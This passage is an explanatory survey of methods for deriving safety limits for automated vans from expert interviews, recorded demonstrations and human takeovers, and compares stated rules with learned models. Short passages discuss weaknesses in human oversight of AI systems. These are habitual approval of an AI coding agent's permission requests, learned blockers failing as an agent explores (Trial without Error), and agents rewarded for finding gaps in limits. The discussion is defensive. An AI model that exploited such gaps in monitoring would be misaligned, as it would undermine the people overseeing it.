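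To find several limits, the algorithm adds them one at a time. At each step it considers only actions that appear in no recorded trip, and forbids the one that a driver without limits would have been most likely to take. It needs a stopping rule, because forbidding anything the driver never did makes her trips at least slightly more probable. If each new limit must raise the average log-likelihood per trip by at least 0.05, the algorithm forbids only what a driver without limits would do on more than about 5% of trips. It would then forbid speeding past tall vans but not driving on the sidewalk. A threshold of 0.01 would be just low enough to forbid driving on the sidewalk, but it would also forbid many harmless things that people seldom do.

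This version doesn't allow for slips, so if the driver passes a tall van at 20 mph even once, the algorithm can no longer learn the limit. A model that allows for slips might assume that a driver with the limit still breaks it on 5% of trips. Ten trips with one fast pass would then favor the limit by 32 to 1, which is weaker evidence but still useful.

Scobee and Sastry also tried their method on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. They learned the walkers' goal from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty, so they didn't have to guess it. A van company could similarly study how its drivers behave on streets without parked vehicles.

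Speeds and positions vary continuously, so an algorithm can't list every forbidden combination. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the list with a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to be permissible in a given situation. Researchers often use this method as a baseline, and it appears in two of the tests below.

### Finding the limit through a game

Kim and colleagues set up the search as a game between two programs. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current limit. The constraint player then looks for a limit that this policy breaks much more than the expert does. In symbols, they solve

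max over *c* and *λ*, min over *π*, of *J*(*π*ₑ, *r* − *λc*) − *J*(*π*, *r* − *λc*)

where *π*ₑ is the expert's policy and *λ*, which can't be negative, sets how heavily a violation counts. The expression is the expert's score minus the program's, after both have paid for their violations. The policy player tries to make it small by scoring well, and the constraint player tries to make it large by choosing a limit that the expert respects and the program doesn't.

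Suppose the policy player starts without a limit and drives at 20 mph past 100 parked vehicles. The constraint player compares the policy player's record with the driver's.

| Candidate limit | Violations by the program | Violations by the driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 12 mph past a tall vehicle | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| At least one meter from parked vehicles | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| No driving after dark | 20 | 20 | 0 |

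The constraint player chooses the speed limit past tall vehicles. In the next round, the policy player obeys that limit, and the constraint player looks for another difference between the program and the driver, which might be the speed outside the school. The game ends when no candidate limit distinguishes the two. Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the game produces a limit under which the program earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true limit barely more than she does.

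The proof assumes that the true limit is among the candidates. If the recordings don't show whether the sidewalk is visible, no number of rounds will produce a limit that depends on it. Engineers therefore need to know which cues to record, and an interview is a good way to find out.

The game can also produce limits that are much too strict. A program that explores will eventually try almost everything, so the constraint player can gain by forbidding whatever the expert didn't happen to do. If all the recordings came from one delivery round, the learned limit might forbid every other street in the city. Kim and colleagues deal with this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share the same limits. A driver who also collects returns and takes the van for repairs will use more streets, and the algorithm can infer that they are safe. The researchers tested the method on simulated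 robots.

### Which limits the recordings can identify

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, asked how much can be proved from such recordings. They reasoned that if an expert who wants the shortest route passes up a shorter one, the shorter one must cross something forbidden. In their example, a robot crosses a grid of 25 cells while avoiding a U-shaped group of them. Any combination of cells might be forbidden, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible limits.

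| Demonstrations | Possible limits left, from routes taken | Possible limits left, from shorter routes not taken as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The routes the expert didn't take rule out all but three possibilities. Two cells remain in doubt, and every shortcut that could settle the question goes through both. At least one of the cells must be forbidden, but demonstrations of this kind can't show whether it is the first, the second or both.

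Chou and colleagues also proved that if a vehicle moves at most a distance Δ*x* between recorded moments, the algorithm can prove a state is unsafe only if that state lies within Δ*x* of the edge of the unsafe region. Any route that goes deeper must first pass through this outer layer, and that is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route. For a van traveling at 20 mph and recorded once a second, the layer is about 9 meters thick. With continuous recording, it shrinks to the edge. Knowing the edge is usually enough for a van, because the van can't enter the region without crossing it.

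All of this assumes that the expert chose the best permitted route, and real people don't always. The researchers had people steer a simulated car around a box and between trees, and allowed for routes up to about 10% worse than the best. If a person's route scored 100 points, where lower is better, the algorithm treated any route scoring below 90 as certainly unsafe and a route scoring 95 as 50% likely to be unsafe. The error was higher than in any of their tests with computed demonstrations.

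In Kim and colleagues' formulation, engineers who want to identify a limit exactly need as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action. A 25-cell grid with four possible moves would require 100. Every one of those experts must also be able to earn more reward without the limit, which rules out drivers who always stay well clear of danger.

They conclude that, for realistic problems, engineers should aim for a policy as safe as the expert's rather than exact recovery. That makes sense for a robot that will repeat the expert's tasks, but it is less satisfactory for a specification, because people need to read a limit to check it.

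### The expert's vehicle is part of the limit

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. Hitting the tree is the failure, but a driver also avoids being 10 meters from it at 20 mph, because her van needs 12.5 meters to stop from that speed. Recordings of safe driving contain neither state, so an algorithm that learns from them forbids both.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, in general, inverse constraint learning finds the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. Their proof assumes a perfect solver and demonstrations that cover every safe state. Because the set depends on what the expert's vehicle can do, it may be wrong for another vehicle.

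| Vehicle | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance from 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's van | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| Automated van that reacts faster | 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 8.9 m |
| Heavily loaded van | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 17.8 m |

A limit learned from the driver would keep the automated van 3.6 meters farther from the tree than necessary, which is a mild wrong prohibition. The limit is somewhat too strict even for the loaded van, provided that the software plans ahead based on the van's own brakes and never enters the learned region. But if the limit is used as a simple check that steps in at 12.5 meters, it becomes a wrong permission, because the check would do nothing when the loaded van was 15 meters away and already unable to stop in time.

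The problem disappears if the expert's vehicle can always escape, for instance because it stops almost instantly. The learned forbidden region then shrinks to the failure itself, which is the same for every vehicle. Qadri and colleagues compared an agile and a less agile simulated car, each with about 200 demonstrations of avoiding a round obstacle, and the forbidden region was larger for the less agile car. They suggest recording experts in different vehicles and forbidding only the states that all the learned limits forbid. The van company could try this with drivers of light, heavy, old and new vans.

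Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used the result to build a safety filter, which overrides a controller only when the system is about to leave the learned safe region. They point out that a limit can also become too strict if the expert departs from the assumed goal while she is safe, because the algorithm then forbids states she merely had no interest in visiting. For example, if a driver always goes past the same coffee shop, the algorithm could infer that the parallel streets are dangerous.

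### Tests from 2026

Many earlier methods either let a program break the limit while learning it or required recordings of unsafe behavior, and neither is acceptable outside a school. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids both. It learns how the vehicle moves from safe demonstrations, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the algorithm treats it as probably forbidden, because an expert doing her best would otherwise have made it.

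The researchers tested the method in four simulated mazes. They scored the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The new method averaged 0.707, while the best earlier method averaged 0.425, even though the earlier method had extra data that could include violations. If the true and learned regions each contained 100 cells, a score of 0.707 would mean that the new method correctly identified about 83 unsafe cells, missed about 17, and wrongly forbade about 17 safe ones.

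On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the same earlier method. In one task, a four-legged robot broke the limit on an average of 2.8 of 1,000 time steps, down from 87.5. In the mazes, however, routes planned with the learned limits still crossed the true ones on 4 to 9% of time steps. No people took part, and the algorithm was given the goal in the main tests.

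Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption that all the experts have the same known goal. Their algorithm sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns a goal for each group and looks for limits that all the groups respect. In the test, two kinds of simulated traveler crossed a small grid. One preferred grass and the other rocks, but neither could enter water. On a 25-cell grid, the mean squared error of the learned limits was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If every cell is either allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.027 is less than one wrong cell on average.

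Sorting the travelers into groups accounted for little of the algorithm's improvement over the older methods. Its error was 0.0233 with two groups and 0.0267 when it treated everyone as a single group. Most of the improvement may have come from learning the goals instead of fixing them in advance. The algorithm also wrongly forbade some cells that nobody had visited, and users have to tell it how many groups to look for.

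*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, recorded from people steering by keyboard. The method estimates how closely each situation resembles the ones people visited and lowers the value of actions in situations that differ from them. It doesn't produce an explicit limit. The table gives the average safety cost per attempt, where lower is better.

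| Task | People | New method | Four older versions | No learning from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 0 | 34.22 | 42.80 to 62.97 | 49.15 |
| Circle without crossing boundaries | 0 | 29.28 | 5.49 to 177.88 | 392.20 |
| Press buttons | 0 | 70.11 | 34.65 to 222.01 | 299.27 |
| Push an object | 0 | 57.20 | 55.80 to 203.10 | 245.36 |

One of the older versions only imitated the people, while all the other programs learned from the task's reward. None of the programs came close to the people on safety in every task. On the first task, two of the older versions did worse than a program that ignored safety. Some of the best safety scores came from robots that had mostly stopped doing the job. In the button-pressing task, for example, the safest program earned −14.12 points for the task, while people earned 14.11.

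The difference between human and machine is discouraging because these tasks are far simpler than driving down a street. Forty safe demonstrations show where people went, but seldom how to recover from a position a person would never get into.

### When the experts have drifted

Even a perfect algorithm would learn only what the experts do, and their habits may have become dangerous. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by business failure, unbearable workload and harm to people. Managers demand efficiency to keep the business from failing, and workers save effort to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures move the work closer to the point where people get hurt, usually through small adjustments that seem sensible at the time.

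Suppose the van drivers used to pass tall vehicles at 12 mph, but their usual speed has crept up to 15 mph over the past four years. If a child steps out 6 meters ahead, a van going 12 mph stops in time, while one going 15 mph hits the child at almost 10 mph. Nobody at the depot has noticed a difference, because at the first section's invented rate of one strike in 10 million passes, drivers who together make 1,000 passes a day would hit someone only about once in 27 years. An algorithm trained on last year's records would therefore treat 15 mph as safe.

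The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, and the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, a seal failed and all seven astronauts died. An algorithm that had learned from the 24 earlier launches would have classified flying despite earlier seal damage as normal expert behavior.

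A company can look for drift by learning the limit separately from each year's records and checking whether it has changed. It can also compare busy days with quiet ones. The danger behind a parked van doesn't depend on how many parcels are left, so if drivers pass one at 15 mph on busy days and 12 on quiet days, some of the difference probably comes from pressure. Neither comparison will reveal a bad habit that everyone has had from the start.

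Other habits are safe only because somebody else compensates for them. The drivers at one depot might reverse into the street without stopping because a guard always holds back pedestrians. The vans' trackers record the maneuver but not the guard. On the guard's day off, the same maneuver could kill someone, however often it has worked before. Rasmussen noted that in a system with several layers of protection, how far one person can safely go depends on whether others have weakened the remaining layers.

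What an expert can safely do depends partly on how other people react. If a driver pulls out into small gaps because other drivers brake for her, the limit learned from her driving depends on their braking. They may react differently to a van with nobody at the wheel. If the company automates its whole fleet using records like hers, it may also remove some of the careful drivers who had been making those gaps safe.

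### Interventions and takeovers

Demonstrations show only what the expert accepts, but when she takes over the controls of an automated van she is supervising, she also shows what she rejects. Liu and colleagues mention that learning from interventions also doesn't require the expert to be able to perform the whole task herself. The approach therefore also suits AI systems that do things no person could do by hand.

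Suppose the automated van approaches tall parked vehicles at various speeds. The supervisor lets it pass at 10, 12 and 13 mph, and brakes when it tries 15 and 16. Her limit seems to lie between 13 and 15 mph. This is more direct evidence than her own driving, because the van reaches speeds she would never choose. The company could also tell her which speeds to expect and test them on a closed track with dummies, so that nobody is in danger while she decides.

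An algorithm that learns a limit from an expert's takeovers must correct for her reaction time. If the van is gaining about 2 mph every second and she takes a second to respond, a takeover at 15 mph means she objected at about 13 mph. An algorithm that ignores the delay will learn a limit that is too lax.

In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Michael Kelly and colleagues used human takeovers to set a limit on a driving program's uncertainty. A person watched the program drive and took control whenever it seemed to be getting into trouble. The researchers recorded how uncertain the program was at those moments and used the later takeovers to derive a threshold above which they could expect it to drive badly. They tested the method in a simulator and with a real car.

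People also take over for reasons other than danger. They may dislike the van's hesitation, distrust it on principle or want to get home. To find out which takeovers were necessary, engineers can simulate what would have happened without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona with trained operators on board. Over those miles and some driverless ones, there were 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that takeovers had probably prevented. A takeover that prevented no contact in the simulation may still reflect a limit, since a driver can reasonably object to a near miss, but the company should ask her about it the same day.

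Silence is harder to interpret than a takeover, because a supervisor who doesn't brake may approve of the speed or may be looking at her phone. Attention tends to fade as a system improves, so the recorded limit can become laxer just because the van has become more reliable. The same can happen when people supervise an AI coding agent that asks for permission before running commands. A rejected command is good evidence of a limit, but the hundredth approval in an afternoon may be only habit. Occasionally planting cases that any attentive person would reject can show how reliable the approvals are.

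*Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) tested how far a program could replace a person in blocking dangerous actions. For about four hours, a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as losing a life in a particular way. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. It prevented all the catastrophes that were simple to recognize and many of the more complex ones. It missed some because the game-playing program kept trying new things and reached situations in which the second program's decisions were wrong. The researchers also estimated that more realistic environments would require an infeasible amount of human supervision.

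An expert's ordinary behavior would never have exposed those errors, because she has no reason to search for gaps in her own limit. A program rewarded for getting past the limit has an incentive to search for them, so engineers should test a learned limit against such a program.

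## Stated rules and learned limits compared directly

A van company with both interview notes and tracker records could write one limit from the notes, learn another from the records, and test both on new cases. Researchers have seldom run comparisons like this. Ben-David and Frank give some of the reasons in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*: few organizations will pay to build two systems for one job, companies keep their good systems secret, and failures are rarely published. The main experiments come from farming, teaching and lending, and none concerns a safety limit.

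### Soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky published the best-known comparison in 1980. It used a program that asks a grower about symptoms and weather, then names the likely soybean disease. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes the program and its results. The researchers gave the program two alternative sets of rules. They created one set by turning plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis into formal rules. A learning program derived the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

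The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew has three main signs: the disease appears in August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew grows on their upper surface. Two further conditions, low rainfall and temperatures that are at least normal, only support the diagnosis. The program averages the conditions in each group and gives the main signs 80% of the weight. If a plant shows all three main signs in a season with normal rain and normal temperatures, its score is

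0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The rule for downy mildew gives the same plant a score of 0.79. The program lists the disease with the highest score first, then any disease scoring within 0.2 of it, so the grower would see powdery mildew followed by downy mildew. These are the results for 340 test cases.

| | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
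| Right disease listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diseases listed per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules listed the right disease almost as often as the learned rules did, so the pathologists had evidently named the right symptoms. Their rules were much worse at ranking, which depends on how much each symptom counts. But the researchers assumed the 80/20 split and counted every condition within each group equally, so some of the gap may come from how they encoded the rules. They also chose the scoring formula and the minimum score for each set of rules by trial and error. If they did this on the same 340 cases, both sets would look better than they were.

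The learning program also had a lot of help from experts. Pathologists had diagnosed its examples, and the research team, which included plant pathologists, had chosen which symptoms and conditions to record. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, add that the program contained background knowledge the researchers had obtained from experts. The study therefore compared two ways of using expert knowledge, and a program without that help might have done worse.

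Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the study in 1990 and 1991 using the public copy of the data. Bloedorn (1992) passed on her notes in *Soybean data explanation*. She found 144 cases that recorded the stem as both normal and fallen over, and 39 that gave a color for a stem canker the plant didn't have. She couldn't reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules, even the simple ones. The public copy evidently wasn't the original file, and neither was a second file she obtained from Michalski's group. In her own analysis, removing the contradictions only raised the average share of cases identified correctly from 82.9% to 83.0%. Errors of this kind probably don't explain a gap of 26 percentage points, but the public data can't be used to confirm the original figures.

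Edwards also found that the two sets of rules contradicted each other about one leaf disease. The pathologists' rule required normal or heavy rain, and the learned rule required normal or light rain. The cases in the public file fitted the learned rule, while those in the second file fitted the pathologists' rule, and she couldn't tell which was right. A program that learns from a file with a reversed column will learn a reversed rule and still score well on test cases from the same file, so a conflict with the experts' rule may be the only sign of the error.

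Some accounts of the soybean work give different figures, 83% for the expert's rules and over 99% for the learned ones. Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction* takes these from a 1976 paper. It also reports that in many practical projects, rule learning with an engineer and an expert using the software together gave far better results than interviews. The article discloses that Michie was a director of a company that sold such software.

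### Rules written in one sitting

Ben-David and Mandel tested learning programs that had no expert knowledge built in. They asked business students to grade up to 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale. Each lecturer had ratings for four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude toward students. The students then tried to write if-then rules that reproduced their own grades. Of the 39 who did the grading, 14 completed a set of rules they were satisfied with, with about 13 rules each.

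For each of the 14 students, the researchers trained several models on 70% of the grades. They then compared how well the models and the student's rules predicted the remaining 30%.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.32 |
| Linear regression | 0.53 |
| Learner that compares ranked examples | 0.55 |
| The student's own rules | 1.27 |

The neural network predicted the grades more accurately than the rules for all 14 students. On average, the students' rules were also less accurate than giving every lecturer the average grade. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so using the average would have produced an error of about 0.98.

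The students' rules were also less consistent than their grades. Two grades were inconsistent if one lecturer was at least as good as another on every quality but got a lower grade. This happened in 1.9% of comparisons between the students' grades and 4.4% of comparisons between grades based on their rules. Most students spent less than 20 minutes on the grading and more than an hour on the rules.

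This gap resembles the articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues measured, except that here the participants wrote the criteria themselves. But they were students judging imaginary lecturers, and the task may not have required expertise. Ben-David and Mandel also treated the first version of the rules as final, which probably mattered most. A student who saw that her rules gave an excellent lecturer a low grade would have corrected them, as builders of expert systems routinely do.

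A finished system did much better in a study of consumer loans. Ben-David and Frank obtained 390 credit ratings from an expert system in use at a leading Israeli financial institution, along with the correct ratings. They trained 36 standard learning models on the same kind of data and tested them on cases held back from training. With ten possible ratings, the best model was right 48.7% of the time and the expert system 43.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Always giving the most common rating would have been right 29.2% of the time. After correction for chance agreement, only two of the 36 models scored higher than the expert system, and neither lead was statistically significant.

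The result changed when the researchers measured how far each prediction was from the correct rating instead of counting exact matches. Seven models then had significantly smaller errors than the expert system. The best model's average error was 0.072, compared with 0.090 for the expert system. Distance matters for a speed limit because recommending 13 mph instead of 12 is a much smaller mistake than recommending 25. But errors toward a higher speed should also count more heavily, and the researchers weighted errors in both directions equally.

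### Tutors' interviews and tutors' replies

Cho and colleagues compared two guides to how expert math tutors think, one based on interviews and one that a language model derived from experts' behavior. They used real tutoring conversations with children in first to fifth grade, each of which ended in a mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. A novice tutor had replied to each mistake, and an expert teacher had written the reply she would have given instead. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read 320 of these conversations with both replies and wrote one guide. The other guide came from earlier cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors.

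The researchers first had GPT-4o follow each guide in replying to 122 new mistakes. Its replies scored 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 with the guide from the conversations than with the one from the interviews. They then gave each guide to about 90 people with no experience tutoring math. The table shows how far these novices' replies scored below the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

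| Guide given to the novices | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with four tutors, in three steps | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any conversations | 0.48 |
| From conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| From conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

With the last guide, the novices scored slightly higher than the experts. That guide outscored the interview guide by 0.52 points, but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit what it learned into three steps, as in the interview guide. The format may therefore explain part of the difference. With the interview guide, the tutor chooses a type of error, a strategy and an intention from long lists, where encouraging the student is one option among many. The best guide's first instruction is to acknowledge the student's effort. The interviewers might have narrowed the gap by writing their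 findings as direct instructions.

The clearest improvement was in tone. Novices with the best guide wrote more caring replies than those with the interview guide, by 0.82 points, but not significantly more useful ones. About 60% of their replies started with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the guide from the conversations did about as well overall as tips from two university websites on correcting students in any subject, though it produced more useful replies, by 0.40 and 0.60 points.

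GPT-4o also scored the replies. As a check, eight experienced math tutors rated 40 of them, and the rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71. The correlation was 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores are less trustworthy for usefulness, which matters more for learning math. Scores from another company's model were broadly similar. But GPT-4o rated its own guided replies 0.68 points above the experts' replies, which suggests that it was rewarding something other than expertise.

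The method needs enough examples and a capable model. With only one to three conversations, the replies were worse and their quality varied. When the researchers repeated the study with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, the interview guide did better than the one from the conversations.

Unlike a trained neural network, a language model's guide is text that experts can read and correct. A company could use the same method on crisis counselors' replies. But if the guide mainly made a chatbot sound kinder, the company would still not know when the chatbot should hand the conversation to a person.

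### When a model of an expert beats the expert

Psychologists have compared experts with statistical models of their judgments since the 1950s. In a method called *bootstrapping*, they ask an expert to judge many cases and fit an equation that predicts her judgments from the available cues. They then check whether the equation predicts the actual outcomes better than she does. It often does, even though it is fitted only to her judgments.

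The *lens model*, named after an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how this is possible. Suppose a driver rates how dangerous each of 100 streets is, and the company later counts how often vans brake hard there. One equation predicts her ratings from recorded cues, such as rain and hidden sidewalks. Another predicts the hard braking from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the relationship between them:

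*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

- *r*ₐ is the driver's accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the hard braking.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the hard braking and the best prediction of it from the cues.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between her ratings and the best prediction of them from the cues, and it measures how consistently she uses the cues.
- *G* is the correlation between the two predictions, which is high if she gives the cues roughly the right weights.
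- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if she notices something useful that the equations miss.

The model of the driver applies her weights with perfect consistency, whereas she may give rain more weight on a tired afternoon than she did in the morning. The model's accuracy is therefore *G* × *R*ₑ. If *G*, *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are all 0.8 and *C* is zero, the model's accuracy is 0.64, while the driver's is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. For her to beat the model, *C* would have to exceed 0.36, which means she would need to notice a good deal that the records leave out, such as an ice cream truck.

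In the 259 tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed, people's judgments had an average accuracy of 0.55, and models of those judgments averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable and when people were less consistent or less experienced. It was smaller when people had to find the cues themselves, as drivers do. In those tasks, *C* averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 when the researchers supplied the cues. These figures may favor the models because they don't come from tests on new cases.

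*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and in which people received no feedback. The models were more accurate than the people they modeled in 42 of 52 tasks, but their average advantage was only 0.07: 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The advantage over experts could be due to chance. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the studies raised the overall advantage to 0.23, so the uncorrected figures may be too low.

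Four of the tasks involved predicting violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients, which is closer to safety work than most of the others. A model of the judge did worse than the judge by 0.01 in one task, equally well in another, and better by 0.03 and 0.06 in the other two. So a company that replaced experienced staff with models of their judgment would gain little accuracy on such tasks but might save their time.

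Bootstrapping research doesn't show that learned limits are better than stated rules. The model's advantage over the expert comes from applying the same weights every time, and a computer can apply a written rule just as consistently. Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (2001), in *Expert Systems for Forecasting*, found only four comparisons between expert systems and bootstrapping models. The bootstrapping models won two and tied two. Expert systems won six comparisons against people's unaided judgment, lost one and tied one. If an expert has stated a reasonable rule, a machine that follows it may well be more reliable than she is, even if the rule omits some of what she knows.

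### Agreement, harm and rare cases

These studies mostly measured agreement with experts. The soybean study appears to have used pathologists' diagnoses as its test cases, the students' grades could be checked only against the students' own opinions, and GPT-4o scored the tutors' replies without any evidence of what the children learned. If a depot's drivers have drifted toward unsafe speeds, a limit learned from their driving would score well on a test of agreement with them, while a rule based on an interview might score worse but protect more people.

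Studies that used actual outcomes avoid this problem, but their averages can hide rare cases. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, had a program learn rules from hospital records. To predict whether breast cancer would return, it used 41 combinations of signs and was right 60% of the time. When the researchers kept only the most common combination for each of the two outcomes, accuracy rose to 68%. Five specialists averaged 64%. When the task was to identify which of 22 places a cancer had started in, the same simplification reduced accuracy from 39% to 29%.

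Some of the 39 combinations dropped for breast cancer probably reflected errors in the records, and others may have described real but unusual patients. Average accuracy can't distinguish the errors from the unusual patients. An engineer who simplified a van's limit in this way could remove the only condition that covers a leaking fuel tanker and see the test score go up.

Standard tests may not include such a case, just as experts may not mention it in interviews. Even when a test includes rare dangers, ranking systems by their number of errors can favor the wrong one. Suppose a company tries two limits on 10,000 passes.

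| | Stated limit | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prohibitions | 300 | 45 |
| Wrong permissions | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99.5% |
| Total harm, if one wrong permission is as bad as 100 wrong prohibitions | 300 | 545 |

The learned limit makes one-sixth as many errors as the stated limit but does more harm. These figures are invented, and a stated limit could just as easily be the one that wrongly permits actions if nobody thought of the tanker during the interviews. No study in this section scored stated and learned limits this way.

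The learning programs also had plenty of labeled examples, often hundreds, and the cases they needed to learn were common in the data. Such examples are scarcer for safety limits, since experts' behavior reveals a limit only when they had a reason to cross it. A company can ask experts to label imaginary or simulated cases instead, but someone must first think of the right cases, which usually requires interviews or accident reports.

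### When conditions change

The two routes may differ most when conditions change, but none of these experiments compared a stated rule with a learned one in that situation. A learned soybean rule shows what could go wrong. Purple seed stain turns soybeans purple, but part of the rule diagnoses it in any plant with normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whatever their color. This presumably worked because no other disease in the examples produced that combination. If a new disease turned normal-sized seeds green and didn't affect the leaves, the program would diagnose it as purple seed stain.

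A pathologist could spot this mistake by reading the rule, but it would be much harder to find in a neural network that had learned the same shortcut. How easily people can audit a learned limit therefore depends on its form, and a developer may reasonably accept somewhat lower accuracy to get rules that experts can check.

A stated rule can also fail under new conditions, but people can adjust it if they know the reason behind it. The driver's limit of 12 mph past a tall van fits a street where a child may step out 6 meters ahead. If the company loads the driver's van so heavily that it brakes at 3 meters per second squared instead of 5, engineers can recalculate the limit using the formula for stopping distance. With the same half-second reaction time, the van can go no faster than about 10 mph and still stop within 6 meters. If the company had only a speed learned from lightly loaded vans,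 it would need new recordings, or an engineer would have to guess what the drivers were allowing for.

This advantage depends on the driver giving her true reason and the interviewer recording it. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to doubt that the reason she gave was the true one. Changing the conditions on a test track and asking her again would be better evidence than her explanation alone.

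### The two routes side by side

In the table, "experiment" means a study in this section measured the point, though not necessarily with experts or in safety work. "Argument" means the point rests on reasoning, including the calculations above.

| | Stated rules | Learned limits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | Less accurate when nobody revises them (experiment), but a finished lending system matched most learned models (experiment) | Usually more accurate, given hundreds of labeled examples (experiment) |
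| Rare cases | Can cover a danger that has never occurred, if someone thinks of it (argument) | Likely to miss dangers that are absent from the data (argument), and simplifying them can leave average accuracy unharmed (experiment) |
| Changed conditions | Engineers can recalculate them if they know the true reason (argument) | May depend on patterns that no longer hold, and often need new data (argument) |
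| Consistency | A computer applies them the same way every time (argument), but students' rules contradicted one another more than their grades did (experiment) | Remove the expert's variation from case to case, which often improves on her accuracy (experiment) |
| Ease of audit | Experts can read and challenge them (argument) | Easy for short if-then rules or written guides, hard for neural networks (argument) |
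| Cost | Students took over an hour to write rules (experiment), and interviews with experts take much longer (argument) | Students graded the examples in under 20 minutes (experiment), but examples of rare dangers may be expensive or impossible to obtain (argument) |

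## Writing, testing and revising the specification

A van company that has both stated and learned limits still has to write them into a document that its software can follow. Each limit can be written in several forms, and each form preserves only part of what the drivers know.

| Form | Example for the van | Preserves | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a margin | 12 mph, minus 1 mph for weak braking and speed errors | A line that anyone can check | The cue and the reason |
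| Conditional rule with exceptions | At most 12 mph where a vehicle hides the sidewalk, except beside a wall | The cues that drivers named | Cues nobody named, and combinations nobody considered |
| Rubric | Points for speed, spacing and smoothness | Trade-offs between several considerations | A sharp line, unless some items are pass-or-fail |
| Decided cases | Clips that drivers marked acceptable or unacceptable | Cues that drivers use but can't name | How far each decision extends |
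| Instruction to defer | Ask a remote operator before passing police who are holding traffic | The person's own judgment | Time, and any answer when nobody is available |

### Thresholds and conditional rules

A threshold needs a margin because the automated van won't perform exactly like the driver's. Her van stops in 5.6 meters from 12 mph. If the automated van brakes at only 4.5 meters per second squared on the worst wet surface, and its speed can drift half a mile per hour above the target, it could need 6.3 meters to stop with a target of 12 mph. With a target of 11 mph, it needs at most 5.5 meters, so the margin is 1 mph. The same calculation gives a margin of 2 mph for a limit of 20 mph.

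Engineers should write down the limit and the margin separately. If the document contains only "11 mph", a colleague may later subtract a second margin or not realize that the number depends on the brakes.

Conditional rules keep more of the driver's knowledge, but they can have gaps. The interviewer's draft began "On a wet street with vehicles parked on both sides", even though the driver had also rejected 15 mph past the tall van on a dry road. The draft doesn't apply on a dry street, so nothing in it would prevent driving at 25 mph there. It covers two of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no conditions (wet road, vehicles on both sides, hidden sidewalk).

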